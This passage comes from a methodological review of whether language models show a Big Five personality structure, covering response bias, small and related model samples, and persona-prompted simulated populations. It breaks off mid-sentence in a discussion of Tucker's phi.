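The intervals for individual factors are wide, and 20 messages may not bring out every behaviour. However, a check without raters gave a similar result. Models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (a correlation of .12), although human ratings of verbosity rose with reply length (.44).

The models' rating scores did not agree even with another kind of self-report. Contreras had written another 60 items that each describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Models' scores on these items had an average correlation of −.067 with their rating scores on the same 12 topics. The five factors may therefore reflect how models answer rating scales, or how they have learned to describe themselves. Either would be a real difference between models, but neither is what psychologists normally mean by a personality trait.

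### Studies that come close

Some studies find the Big Five in language models' answers, but they don't compare different models answering as themselves. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that BFI-44 items fall into the same five groups as in human data when answered by Gemma, GPT-OSS 120B and two other models, and that these groups are almost perfectly stable when the analysis is repeated on resampled data. Each digital twin simulates a particular person, so the variation in answers comes from the people the models imitate.

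*LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned Big Five items into open questions about a model's use of language, had another model score the answers, and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The study used GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 and obtained many sets of answers by putting persona descriptions in the prompt, so it cannot show how models differ when they are not assigned a persona.

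### Few models and many items

The samples of models are small by the standards of personality research, where a common rule of thumb is at least 100 respondents or five per item. At five per item, a 44-item questionnaire would need 220 models, and Contreras's 240 items would need 1,200. Few research groups could test that many models, and that many meaningfully different models may not exist.

With 25 respondents, the correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about .20, and roughly one pair in twenty will correlate .40 or more in either direction by chance. There are 28,680 pairs among 240 items, so about 1,400 pairs would correlate that strongly even if every answer were random. Factor analysis can produce factors from these chance correlations, and selecting the items that load well makes those factors look more coherent.

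By a rough calculation, if the average answers of 25 models to 240 items were pure noise, the same selection rules would leave around nine items per factor, with an alpha near .75. Rotation would raise both figures somewhat. Contreras's factors have 10 to 29 items and alphas of at least .93, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation. Items about the same kind of behaviour also tend to end up on the same factor, which noise would not produce. Contreras presents the alphas from the confirmatory runs as independent of the item selection, but they come from the same 25 models used to select the items, and the structure could look quite different in another 25.

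Factor analysis across models is easier when there are fewer variables. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to the scores of 156 models on 10 ability benchmarks. A single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loads above .76 on it. With more than 15 models per variable and high loadings, the result is much less likely to depend on the particular sample. It also suggests that personality studies could check whether a general personality dimension closely follows general ability. If it does, the dimension may only show how well models handle questionnaires.

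### Related models and an undefined population

Even a large number of models may contain much less independent information than it suggests. Models from one family often share training data, methods and sometimes an original base model, so their answers can be similar for reasons that have nothing to do with a general structure of personality. If two items are unrelated, and any two models from the same family have answers that correlate ρ on each item, then *n* models in families of size *m* are worth about

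*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ²)

independent models for estimating the correlation between those items. The 244 models of Zierahn and colleagues come to about five per family. If the families were equally large, the effective number would be 122 for a ρ of .5 and 69 for a ρ of .8. Contreras's sample loses less because 13 of the 17 developers contribute only one model. Adjusting for the unequal families leaves about 20 and 15 of the 25.

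Nobody has established how large ρ is, and the evidence is mixed. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) reports that the BFI-2 profiles of six models formed distinct clusters, which it links to the models' architecture. Six models are too few to separate the effect of architecture from that of developer or size. Contreras found no reliable link between self-reported profiles and architecture, size or country of origin, though a sample of 25 models would reveal only large differences. In the data of Plisiecki and colleagues, models from the same provider can score far apart. Scores on their broad dimension range from −10.34, for GPT-5.4 Pro, to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scores 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 5.52.

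Models from different developers can also resemble one another because they were trained on the same texts, including the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tests whether 21 models from major families have memorised the items, can identify how they are scored and can answer so as to reach a particular score. It finds strong contamination for the BFI-44. People who take a personality test seldom know its scoring key. If models use the key when they answer, their answers to items for the same trait could correlate across models because the key groups those items together. This would make the Big Five easier to find, so it cannot easily explain why four of the dimensions merged in the study by Zierahn and colleagues. Contreras's new items avoid the problem because no model had been trained on them or their scoring key.

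A sample of language models also lacks a clearly defined population. A survey of adults in one country samples a population that exists independently of the survey, so researchers can check whether some groups are missing. There is no agreed list of language models, and no rule for when two versions count as separate respondents. Counting every published model equally gives a developer with ten variants ten times the influence of a developer with one. Weighting models by how much people use them would let a few products determine the factors. The mix of models can also change within months as developers replace them, and Contreras limits the conclusions to models available in early 2026.

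## How response bias can pass for a trait when models are compared

The extraversion items may have failed to hold together across Contreras's models partly because some models agree more than others, whatever the statement. In people, psychologists call this habit acquiescence, or yea-saying, and the opposite nay-saying. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* reports that models often agree with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". If most items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the trait score, a yea-saying model scores high on every trait, and differences in yea-saying between models look like differences in personality. Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the apparent difference between models comes from yea-saying.

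### Separating the trait from the bias

Their response model treats each answer as a sum. When respondent *i* answers item *j*, the answer is

*xᵢⱼ* = *m* + *kⱼ*(*θᵢ* − *m*) + *bᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θᵢ* is the respondent's trait level, *bᵢ* is the response bias and *eᵢⱼ* is noise. The keying *kⱼ* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction.

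Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's mean answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before any reverse-scoring, are then

*Fᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *bᵢ*

*Rᵢ* = 2*m* − *θᵢ* + *bᵢ*

Half the difference between these means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

*θᵢ* = *m* + (*Fᵢ* − *Rᵢ*)/2

*bᵢ* = (*Fᵢ* + *Rᵢ*)/2 − *m*

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 has a trait estimate of 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 and a bias of 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0. This respondent tends to agree with items keyed in either direction and is close to the midpoint on the trait. But a researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2, and one who used only the reverse-keyed items would report 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. If the trait were neuroticism, the first researcher would conclude that the respondent was anxious, and the second that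 the same respondent was calm.

If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, a trait level *θ* and bias *b* give a usual trait score of *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*. The same trait level and bias would give a score of 3.3 on the neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO-300, where 27 of 60 items are reverse-keyed, and 3.8 on a scale keyed like BFI-44 openness, where only two of ten are.

To find out whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias, Meyer and colleagues correlated *F* with *R* across respondents. The constant 2*m* has no effect on the covariance, so

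Cov(*F*, *R*) = Cov(*θ* + *b*, −*θ* + *b*)

= −Var(*θ*) + Cov(*θ*, *b*) − Cov(*b*, *θ*) + Var(*b*)

= Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

The correlation is negative if respondents differ more in trait and positive if they differ more in bias. If trait and bias are also uncorrelated, *F* and *R* both have the variance Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*). Their correlation *r* is then the difference between the two variances divided by their sum, and the share of bias is

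Var(*b*) / (Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*)) = (1 + *r*)/2

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models, of which 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item of the IPIP-NEO-300 once, in a fresh context and at temperature zero. The human answers came from an archive of 20,993 people. The table shows the correlations between forward and reverse means.

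| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .73 | .63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | .57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | .81 | .74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | .61 | .55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | .68 | .59 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + .68)/2 = 84 per cent in models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9 per cent in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90 per cent in models and from 9 to 16 per cent in people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, which the formula counts as pure bias, but the share is still 78 to 87 per cent without them. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by .08 at most, so trouble with negation does not explain the result.

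Larger open models were hardly less biased than smaller ones. The correlations between the logarithm of the number of parameters and the size of the bias lay between −.14 and −.25, and none was significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's for openness and extraversion.

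Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people, and even the proprietary models were consistently more biased than that average. They averaged to remove noise from the human figures, but averaging also lets yea-sayers and nay-sayers cancel out, so it understates the bias of a typical person.

### High alphas and false factors

A shared bias can make items appear to measure the same thing. Meyer and colleagues showed this with 24 further instruments on risk-taking, for which they had answers from 1,507 people. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In such a task, an item's keying depends on which label the risky option has. A risk-seeking model should choose the risky option whether it is labeled A or B, whereas a model biased toward the letter B chooses B both times.

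Across these instruments and the five Big Five scales, the models looked less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose. That proportion correlated −.95 with the average correlation between an instrument's items, compared with −.41 in people. When few or no items were reverse-keyed, the models' items correlated .61 on average and Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −.52 on one task.

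The response model predicts such a drop. After reverse-scoring, a forward-keyed item measures *θ* + *b* and a reverse-keyed item measures *θ* − *b*. Suppose the trait accounts for 10 per cent of each item's variance, bias for 50 per cent and noise for 40 per cent. Two items with the same keying then correlate .10 + .50 = .60, and two with opposite keying correlate .10 − .50 = −.40.

| Ten-item scale | Pairs with the same keying | Pairs with opposite keying | Average correlation | Alpha |
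|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forward-keyed | 45 | 0 | .60 | .94 |
| Five forward-keyed, five reverse-keyed | 20 | 25 | .04 | .32 |

The respondents are the same in both rows, and most researchers would call the first scale highly reliable.

Bias can also tie different traits together. If a model's bias is the same on every trait, the covariance between its scores on traits *c* and *d*, across models, is

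Cov(score *c*, score *d*) = Cov(*θ*_c, *θ*_d) + (1 − 2*p*_c)(1 − 2*p*_d) Var(*b*)

If all items are forward-keyed and there is no noise, scores on two unrelated traits with equal variance correlate at a value equal to the share of score variance that comes from response bias. If that share were 84 per cent, a single dimension would account for (1 + 4 × .84)/5 = 87 per cent of the variance in five trait scores. A researcher would find one general factor even though the five traits were independent. If 45 per cent of the items were reverse-keyed, the correlation between two trait scores would be only .05.

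Response bias could contribute to the merging of four dimensions that Zierahn and colleagues found, although bias alone would have to account for at least 92 per cent of the variance in scores to produce correlations of .92 between unrelated traits. The direction of the correlations with neuroticism would help to identify the cause. Yea-saying raises neuroticism scores along with the others, while a tendency to describe oneself favourably lowers neuroticism scores.

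Balanced scales protect the trait scores from this bias, but not a factor analysis of single items. The bias still makes all the raw answers rise and fall together, so after reverse-scoring it can appear as an extra factor that separates forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* describes how acquiescence also creates correlations between items with unrelated content in human data. According to *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, personality structure is less clear in children and adolescents because they differ so much in how they use the rating scale. Some prefer 4 and 5 whatever the item, and others prefer 1 and 2. In this respect, the models resemble young respondents more than adults.

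### Social desirability counts as trait

Response bias in this sense is different from social desirability, the tendency to choose the answer that makes a good impression. A model that gives socially desirable answers disagrees with "Worry about things" and agrees with a reverse-keyed item about staying relaxed. If its forward mean is 1.5 and its reverse mean is 4.5, the formulas give a trait level of 1.5 and a bias of zero. Meyer and colleagues therefore count desirable answering as trait variance. Some or even all of the remaining 10 to 19 per cent of the differences between models could be differences in how favourably they describe themselves.

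There is good evidence that models favor socially desirable answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and found this tendency in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In a Stanford HAI interview, *large language models just want to be liked*, the researchers said that shuffling and paraphrasing the questions made no difference. Reverse-coding them reduced the bias but "didn't work very well". The response model would predict this, because reverse-keyed items cancel a preference for one end of the scale but not a preference for the flattering answer.

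Contreras's results suggest that this kind of trait variance can be considerable. On the BFI-44, four of the nine conscientiousness items are reverse-keyed, and alpha across the 25 models was .72. Response bias alone would give such a scale a negative alpha. Under the response model, an alpha of .72 means the trait accounts for at least 22 per cent of an average item's variance. So the models in that sample differed in conscientiousness as the response model defines it, though differences in how favourably they described themselves would produce the same alpha.

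Meyer and colleagues argue that the directional bias is not a by-product of training models to please users, since such training should make them all lean towards agreement. But in their data, some models leaned one way and some the other. Other studies also found no general tendency to agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. In English, all five answered "no" more often when a neutral choice became a yes/no question. Four also did so when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

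These differences in direction make the bias a problem for comparisons between models, because if all the models were biased equally in the same direction, the correlations between items would not change.

### Answers that only look like bias

The response model treats any shift shared by forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items as bias, even if there is a good reason for it. A model might answer 1 to both "Love large parties" and "Avoid crowds" because it has no body and goes to neither. The formulas would give it a trait level of 3 and a bias of −2, the largest possible, even though it answered based on the items' content. The broad dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found suggests models differ in how they treat such items.

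The lotteries and other tasks are less open to this objection because choosing between two gambles requires no body or feelings. Consistency also collapsed on these tasks when the keying was balanced, which supports the explanation that some models prefer a label or a position. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within one type of instrument than between questionnaires and tasks. The bias may therefore have different causes in each, so the task results do not show how much of the bias on personality items comes from their content. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's bias on the original items with its bias on items adapted for language models.

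### One answer per item and few frontier models

Temperature zero removes sampling noise, but it can exaggerate the bias of an undecided model. Suppose a model gives probabilities of .35, .33 and .32 to the answers 4, 3 and 2 on every item. Its answers would average 3.03 over many random runs, but at temperature zero it always answers 4 and has a bias of 1.0. Meyer and colleagues partly addressed this concern by also extracting the probabilities of the permitted answers. They tested ten conditions that varied how answers were obtained, the order of the options and whether the model saw earlier items. The correlation between keying and consistency stayed between −.83 and −.95. Because these checks concern consistency, they do not show how the bias shares of 81 to 90 per cent would change.

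The assumption that trait and bias are uncorrelated affects only the conversion into a percentage. The cross terms in the covariance cancel whether or not the two are correlated, so a positive correlation between *F* and *R* still means that bias varies more than trait. If trait and bias correlated .50 in either direction, the share for neuroticism would fall from 84 to 81 per cent, and if they correlated .80, it would fall to 74 per cent.

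The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The median size in the panel was 7.5 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate. Their forward and reverse means correlated positively, but less strongly than in the open models. With only ten models, a hypothetical correlation of .30 would have a 95 per cent interval from −.41 to .78, which corresponds to a bias share of 30 to 89 per cent.

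Newer models still show response bias in larger samples of answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed the action, and Huang varied the order and labels of the answers independently. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of .70 towards the word "no" and .21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had no clear preference for either word, but even with the neutral labels A and B, it had a bias of .42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition.

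Huang also measured each model's position on the dilemmas with graded ratings and with free-text decisions that a second model classified. The two measures had a median correlation of .87. A model can therefore have a strong response bias and still hold a stable position that a better-designed test can recover. This evidence concerns how one model's views vary from dilemma to dilemma, and most models ranked the dilemmas similarly, so it does not show that models differ in personality.

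### A large share of a small difference

Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models to response bias, while Zierahn and colleagues attribute 3 per cent of total score variance to differences between models. These results are compatible because the percentages have different denominators. If both held in one dataset, with a bias share of 84 per cent, bias would account for .03 × .84 = 2.5 per cent of the total variance and trait for 0.5 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, since the two studies used different models and items.

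Bias can account for a high share of the variance even when it is small, if trait levels vary little. Suppose bias has a variance of .10 in both people and models, while trait levels have a variance of 1.00 in people and .02 in models. The bias share is then 9 per cent in people and 83 per cent in models, although both groups are equally biased. For the proprietary models, whose bias on two traits was no larger than the median person's, a high share would mostly reflect very similar trait levels. The open models have larger biases, so a high share for them probably reflects both the bias and similar trait levels.

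The denominator also leaves out ways in which models differ on particular items. The response model has no term for a model's reaction to one item, so any such reaction counts as noise and largely averages out. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, estimated this part separately for ten open models, which rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how exciting or how masculine a word is. They split each rating into

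rating = overall mean + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The word term is the part of the ratings that the models share, and it accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance on average. The model term is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, which corresponds to response bias. The word × model term is the part specific to how one model rates one word. It accounted for 16.9 per cent on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for ratings of its association with gender.

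A model's own deviations on 13 properties also predicted its deviations on the fourteenth better than other models' deviations did. So models differ in ways that response bias cannot explain, at least in how they judge words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour, and did not test whether the differences resemble the Big Five.

### Balanced keying and other remedies

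The simplest remedy is to make half of each trait's items reverse-keyed, as Soto and John did for the BFI-2. The bias then raises the score on one half and lowers it on the other. These effects cancel exactly only if the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item, which *Measuring single constructs by single items* describes as unlikely. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* confirms that item-level analyses of balanced scales still need an additional factor for acquiescence. Balance is necessary even so, because without reverse-keyed items there is no way to estimate the bias from the answers.

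The additional factor has the same loading on every raw answer, so it represents *bᵢ* in the response model. Statisticians call it a random intercept, and *Random intercept EFA of personality scales* combines it with exploratory factor analysis of Big Five questionnaires. Including this factor can clarify the structure without making individual respondents' scores more accurate, as the title of *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* indicates. The structure matters more than individual scores for determining whether five factors exist across models.

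Another approach is to have respondents choose between statements instead of rating each one. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* (Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues, 2019) compares such forced-choice questionnaires with statistical corrections for acquiescence and social desirability. A forced choice removes the option of agreeing with everything, and pairing equally flattering statements can reduce the effect of desirability. With language models, researchers would also have to balance the order and labels of the statements, given the preferences Huang found.

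Meyer and colleagues propose a less demanding but untested method, which is to reverse the response scale for half the items, so that 5 means strong agreement on some and strong disagreement on others. Reversing it for all the items did not help, because if a model tends to choose high numbers or the last option, its answers are still biased in the same direction on every item. Reversing half would cancel these tendencies, but not a tendency to choose the word "agree".

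None of these remedies would by itself produce the Big Five, because the trait differences left after removing the bias may be small or follow a different pattern. Meyer and colleagues have published their cleaned data, which cover 56 models and the 30 facets of the IPIP-NEO-300. Researchers could subtract each model's estimated bias and check whether the facets form five groups.

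## One model answering as many different people

Comparisons between models are limited by the number of models available, but a single model can supply thousands of simulated respondents if persona prompts tell it to answer as a different person each time. Researchers can then use factor analysis to look for items whose answers vary together across these respondents. Some have found groups of items that resemble the Big Five. The result depends heavily on how the prompts describe the people, because most of the variation in the answers comes from those descriptions.

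### Fifty biographies, 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues built the best-known population of this kind for their 2023 preprint, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They took 50 short self-descriptions from a dataset of dialogues, with sentences such as "I like to remodel homes". They combined each description with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 respondents per model. Each respondent rated 419 items from the IPIP-NEO-300, the BFI-44 and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. Each item had a separate prompt, so correlations between items could come only from the description or wording that the prompts shared.

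The larger instruction-tuned models answered items for the same trait consistently. For GPT-4o, Cronbach's alpha on the IPIP-NEO-300 was between .95 and .97. Having 60 items per trait makes such values easier to reach, since an alpha of .97 then requires an average correlation of only .35. Base models were much less consistent. PaLM 62B, an older Google model, had an alpha of −.55 for conscientiousness, although omega, a related index based on a factor model, was 1.00. Response bias would explain this combination, since it makes the raw answers correlate but lowers alpha after reverse-scoring.

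In GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated .90 on average. Different traits correlated less, but the published differences between same-trait and different-trait correlations imply an average absolute correlation between different traits of about .42 for GPT-4o and .56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In people, the five traits correlate only weakly. In the larger instruction-tuned models, most correlations with the other tests were in the expected direction. For example, more agreeable characters reported less aggression.

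Serapio-García and colleagues nevertheless considered ordinary factor analysis unsuitable for these data. They were using existing questionnaires rather than building new ones, and they argued that simple trait averages need no factor analysis if they correlate with other measures as expected. That may justify using the scores, but it does not show how many dimensions the answers have. Their statistical reason is more convincing, which is that the 1,250 respondents share 50 biographies, each used 25 times, and so do not vary independently. For differences between characters, the sample size is closer to 50, which gives a correlation near zero a standard error of about .14.

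The researchers still ran an exploratory analysis, with explicit caution, on the 13 models whose data met minimum statistical requirements. In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, Google's largest model in the study, more than 72 per cent of the items loaded at least .30 on the expected factor. In Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45 per cent did. This criterion is generous because the researchers fixed the number of factors at five, named each one after the trait whose items loaded most strongly on it, and let an item pass even if it loaded more strongly on another factor. The factors also matched the ordinary trait scores unevenly. In GPT-4o, the correlation was .90 for openness but only .41 for extraversion.

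### Poor fit in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Two other early studies used similar descriptions and reached more negative conclusions. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the failures still matter.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first gave the IPIP-50 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without personas. All three models tended to agree with items keyed in opposite directions. The paper's measure of this tendency is twice the response bias *b* in Meyer and colleagues' model, so its values of 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75 points. GPT-4's value was higher than that of 89 per cent of about a million people.

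The researchers then had each model answer the BFI-2 as 100 different characters. The table shows the results when all the items were in one conversation.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | .72 | .92 | .94 | .87 |
| CFI, each trait analysed separately with one factor | .74 | .78 | .49 | .79 |
| CFI, all items with five factors | .36 | .58 | .32 | .71 |
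| RMSEA, all items with five factors | .10 | .12 | .39 | .07 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha but the worst fit, so Sühr and colleagues warn against reading alpha as evidence of a trait. GPT-4 came close to people on single traits but not on all five together. An exploratory analysis also didn't show a clean pattern of five groups in any of the models.

The comparison with people is less exact than the table suggests. The human figures for five factors come from a different questionnaire, the IPIP-50, and fit indices tend to look worse when 100 respondents answer 60 items. The researchers report that GPT-4's fit dropped to a CFI of .55 when they added facets within each trait. A correctly estimated factor model with facets should fit about as well as the simpler one or better, so the drop probably reflects a specification or estimation problem.

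*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) compared two kinds of persona in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first kind were 150 everyday self-descriptions like those in the earlier studies. The second were 1,000 profiles of real participants in a BBC survey, giving mostly demographic facts such as age, sex, education, occupation and income.

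When GPT-4 answered as personas based on everyday descriptions, the items had loadings comparable to those in people, except for neuroticism, where all but one fell below .40. The five traits correlated far more strongly with one another than they do in people. With personas based on demographic profiles, only three or four of the 13 scales and subscales reached an alpha of .70, and the five-factor model could not be estimated for GPT-4. Petrov and colleagues conclude that neither kind of persona reproduced the expected structure.

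### Demographic profiles describe groups

The failure with demographic profiles was to be expected, even if the models knew exactly how demographics relate to personality. A model that always gives the average answer of people who fit a description can reproduce only the covariance between group averages. But demographics are only weakly related to personality, so most of the covariance behind the Big Five lies among people with the same description. If demographics explained 5 per cent of the variance in each trait, the simulation would miss the other 95 per cent. A factor analysis would then describe how groups differ, and that pattern need not match the one among individuals, as in Robinson's census example.

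Models can estimate group averages fairly well. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −.03 to .52. Accurate averages would still not capture differences between people from the same country.

Everyday descriptions give a model more information about individual character. Someone who works in an animal shelter may well be kind, and someone who goes line dancing is probably not very shy. But whoever selects the descriptions determines which hints occur together. If the kind characters happen to have hobbies that suggest tidiness, agreeableness and conscientiousness will correlate across the sample.

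### When the experimenter supplies the factors

The problem is more serious if the prompt describes people in terms of the Big Five. If a character's answers depend linearly on the traits named in the prompt, their covariance matrix across all the characters has the usual factor form,

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ

The language model determines the loadings in Λ, because it must infer, for example, that a conscientious person would agree with "Is persistent, works until the task is finished". The experimenter determines how many traits vary and, through Φ, how they correlate. As long as the model interprets the items correctly, the experimenter would find as many factors as the traits they varied independently, whether three or five. The number of factors is therefore circular evidence for the Big Five, but the loadings are still a fair test of whether the model can infer how traits affect answers.

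Serapio-García and colleagues ran experiments of this kind alongside their main one. They described characters with 104 trait adjectives, mostly from Goldberg's Big Five markers, at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of 12 models, the scores followed the instructed levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least .80. This shows that the models could turn a description such as "extremely talkative" into matching questionnaire answers, but it cannot show that five dimensions emerge on their own.

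*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) uses a more recent method that makes the circularity explicit. It conditions a small model on numerical positions on five factors, drawn from a distribution with human correlations between the traits. The correlations between the simulated traits then follow the human pattern (*r* = .95), which the paper describes as partly expected. The loadings on 20 held-out items are more informative, and their average congruence with human loadings was .850.

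### Changing the population changes the factors

In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) repeated an influential lexical study behind the six-factor HEXACO model, with 310 characters played by GPT-4 in place of 310 people. They did not fix the number of factors in advance. Each character rated itself on 1,710 adjectives and explained every rating. GPT-4 also wrote the characters' biographies, which gave a name, age, occupation, interests and a few facts about personality.

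One population followed the distribution of occupations in the census for England and Wales. Neither five nor six factors reproduced the human structure well in this group, and Mercer and colleagues preferred a solution with ten. Some human dimensions split up, such as emotionality, which was spread over factors for gendered terms, sentimentality and anxiety. In another population, mainly professionals such as architects and graphic designers, they preferred eight factors, and honesty-humility was missing.

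The researchers traced the missing factor to the biographies. They had asked GPT-4 for two positive facts and one negative fact about each character, but for the professionals it tended to choose mild faults such as bad time management. All 310 professionals therefore gave the same answer to words such as "deceitful" and "dishonest", so those answers could not correlate with any others. For the census population, the researchers obtained a broader range of faults, and dishonesty became the first factor, with "sly", "sneaky" and "deceptive" all loading above .90.

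The difference between ten and eight factors is less certain. Mercer and colleagues chose the solution with the highest average alpha, but several alphas in their smaller solutions were negative. Adjectives that load strongly on the same factor should correlate positively once opposites are reversed, so the calculation probably left some opposites unreversed. The disappearance of honesty-humility doesn't depend on this choice. Mercer and colleagues also cite a study by de Winter and colleagues with 2,000 personas, in which the correlations between Big Five traits changed with the set of personas.

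### Copies of real people

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* bases each character on a real person instead of inventing a population. The main personality analysis uses a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had answered more than 500 questions. Four models received varying amounts of information about each person, from demographics alone to a long record of survey answers, and predicted that person's answers to the BFI-44.

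The researchers linked items by their partial correlations (the correlations that remain after accounting for the other items) and searched the resulting network for clusters, rather than using ordinary factor analysis. The twins' five clusters were stable in resampled data, so they don't depend on a few respondents, but individual items may still play different roles than they do in people.

A direct comparison with the human originals gave a weaker result. To obtain matching clusters, the researchers removed items that changed clusters too often, then items that fell into the wrong trait. They rejected a match only if they had to remove more than half the items for any trait, so they could remove up to 21 of the 44 items and still count the rest as a partial match. Even among the retained items, the strength of the links within clusters differed between twins and people, especially for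 openness. The networks therefore had partial configural invariance (the same groups, after removing items) but not full metric invariance (the same loadings).

Simulated answers can match real ones more closely on other questionnaires. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports equal loadings in real and simulated answers to a scale measuring shame about using AI. A narrow scale like this is easier to reproduce than five broad traits.

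Adding information improved the twins' predictions, and facts related to the target traits worked about as well as the whole record. This makes the five clusters hard to interpret. The prompts did not state Big Five scores, but they contained real people's answers to related questions, and those answers are already correlated. The model may have carried this structure over from the prompts instead of producing it itself.

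Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave several models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 Big Five items and had the models predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on topics such as stress, anxiety and self-compassion. The correlations between scales in the predicted data closely followed the human pattern. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human correlations explained 92 per cent of the variance in the simulated ones. However, the simulated correlations were too strong. Gemini's regression slope was 1.42, and every other model's was also above 1. Presenting each target item separately did not change the slope, so carry-over between answers does not explain the inflated correlations.

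Liu and colleagues suggest that the models act as idealised participants who filter out the random error in human answers. A simpler explanation is that the models know nothing about these people except their Big Five answers. If a linear regression predicts a scale from the Big Five with a multiple correlation *R*, the predicted scores correlate with each trait at

*r*(predicted) = *r*(human) / *R*

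because the prediction omits everything unrelated to the Big Five. An *R* of .70 would give a slope of 1.43. Any consistent predictor with the same limited information would therefore exaggerate the correlations, without any special insight into human psychology. The study does show that models know a good deal about how the Big Five relate to other characteristics. It cannot show whether the five factors would emerge, because the human answers in the prompt already contained them.

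The table compares what the models learned about each character.

| Study | Information in the prompt | How trait differences could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, real profiles | Mostly demographics | Only through group differences |
| Serapio-García and colleagues, main experiment | Everyday facts | Through hints in the selected facts |
| Sühr and colleagues | Everyday facts | Through hints in the selected facts |
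| Mercer and colleagues | Biography with personality facts | Partly stated |
| *Digital Twins*, richest condition | A real person's survey answers | Through related human answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to 20 Big Five items | Fully stated |
| *Beyond Persona Prompting* | Positions on five factors | Fully stated, with human correlations |

The studies that use demographic or everyday descriptions come closest to avoiding circularity, and they provide the weakest evidence for five factors. A better test would need descriptions detailed enough to distinguish individuals but chosen without regard to personality, such as life histories from a random sample of people. Researchers would also have to avoid fixing the number of factors in advance.

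### How a high phi can mislead

Even without circular prompts, a comparison with human loadings can look better than it is. Suppose four items load .8, .7, .6 and .5 on a factor in people, and .5, .6, .7 and .8 in a simulated sample. The order is exactly reversed, but Tucker's phi is

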